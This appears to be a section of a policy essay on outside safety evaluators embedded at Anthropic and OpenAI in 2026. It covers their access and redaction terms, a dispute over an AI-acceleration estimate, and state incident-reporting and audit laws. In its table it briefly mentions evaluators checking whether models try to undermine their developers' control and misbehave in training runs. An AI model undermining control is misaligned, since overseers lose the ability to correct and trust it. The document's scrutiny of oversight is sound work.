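In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

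Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun this work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

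These are better terms than METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted any part of their review or blocked it. It did neither, but readers had to rely on METR's word that Anthropic had not changed the review's conclusions.

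The right to redact mattered more in November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential information to help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to list, in general terms, what it could not discuss. Readers therefore knew how much was missing but could not check the reasoning.

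*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate of just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace.

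OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI named four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Group | What it will examine | What it can publish |
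|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Terms not given in these accounts |
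| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | One report, with nothing about models used only inside the company |

All four projects concern alignment, monitoring or training, so none is designed to find out whether a dangerous capability result changed a launch. Transluce could study a model that OpenAI dropped before release and still be unable to publish the results, because the restriction on Transluce covers models used only inside the company. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them in private.

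Researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's new safety programme falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two groups seem able to speak to its staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These limits would make it hard to learn that leaders had changed a launch plan after a test, because much of the evidence would be in conversations and messages.

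OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work is valuable because an inconclusive report could otherwise look reassuring.

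An evaluator could reduce the selection problem without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many frontier models a company trained in a year, how many it dropped, and how many of those it dropped after a dangerous capability result. To judge whether the results caused those decisions, the evaluator would also need dated launch plans and the dates when leaders received the results. Neither company has announced such a count.

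### What state laws require

State laws will reveal some events that companies might prefer to keep private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, who may know why a model was never released. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

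A cancelled launch is not an incident under these laws if nothing has gone wrong outside the tests. A separate California rule comes closer to covering such decisions. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the public does not automatically see those summaries.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors who could inspect the records of abandoned models might learn why a company dropped them, but how much the public learned would depend on the audit's scope and on what the developer had to publish.
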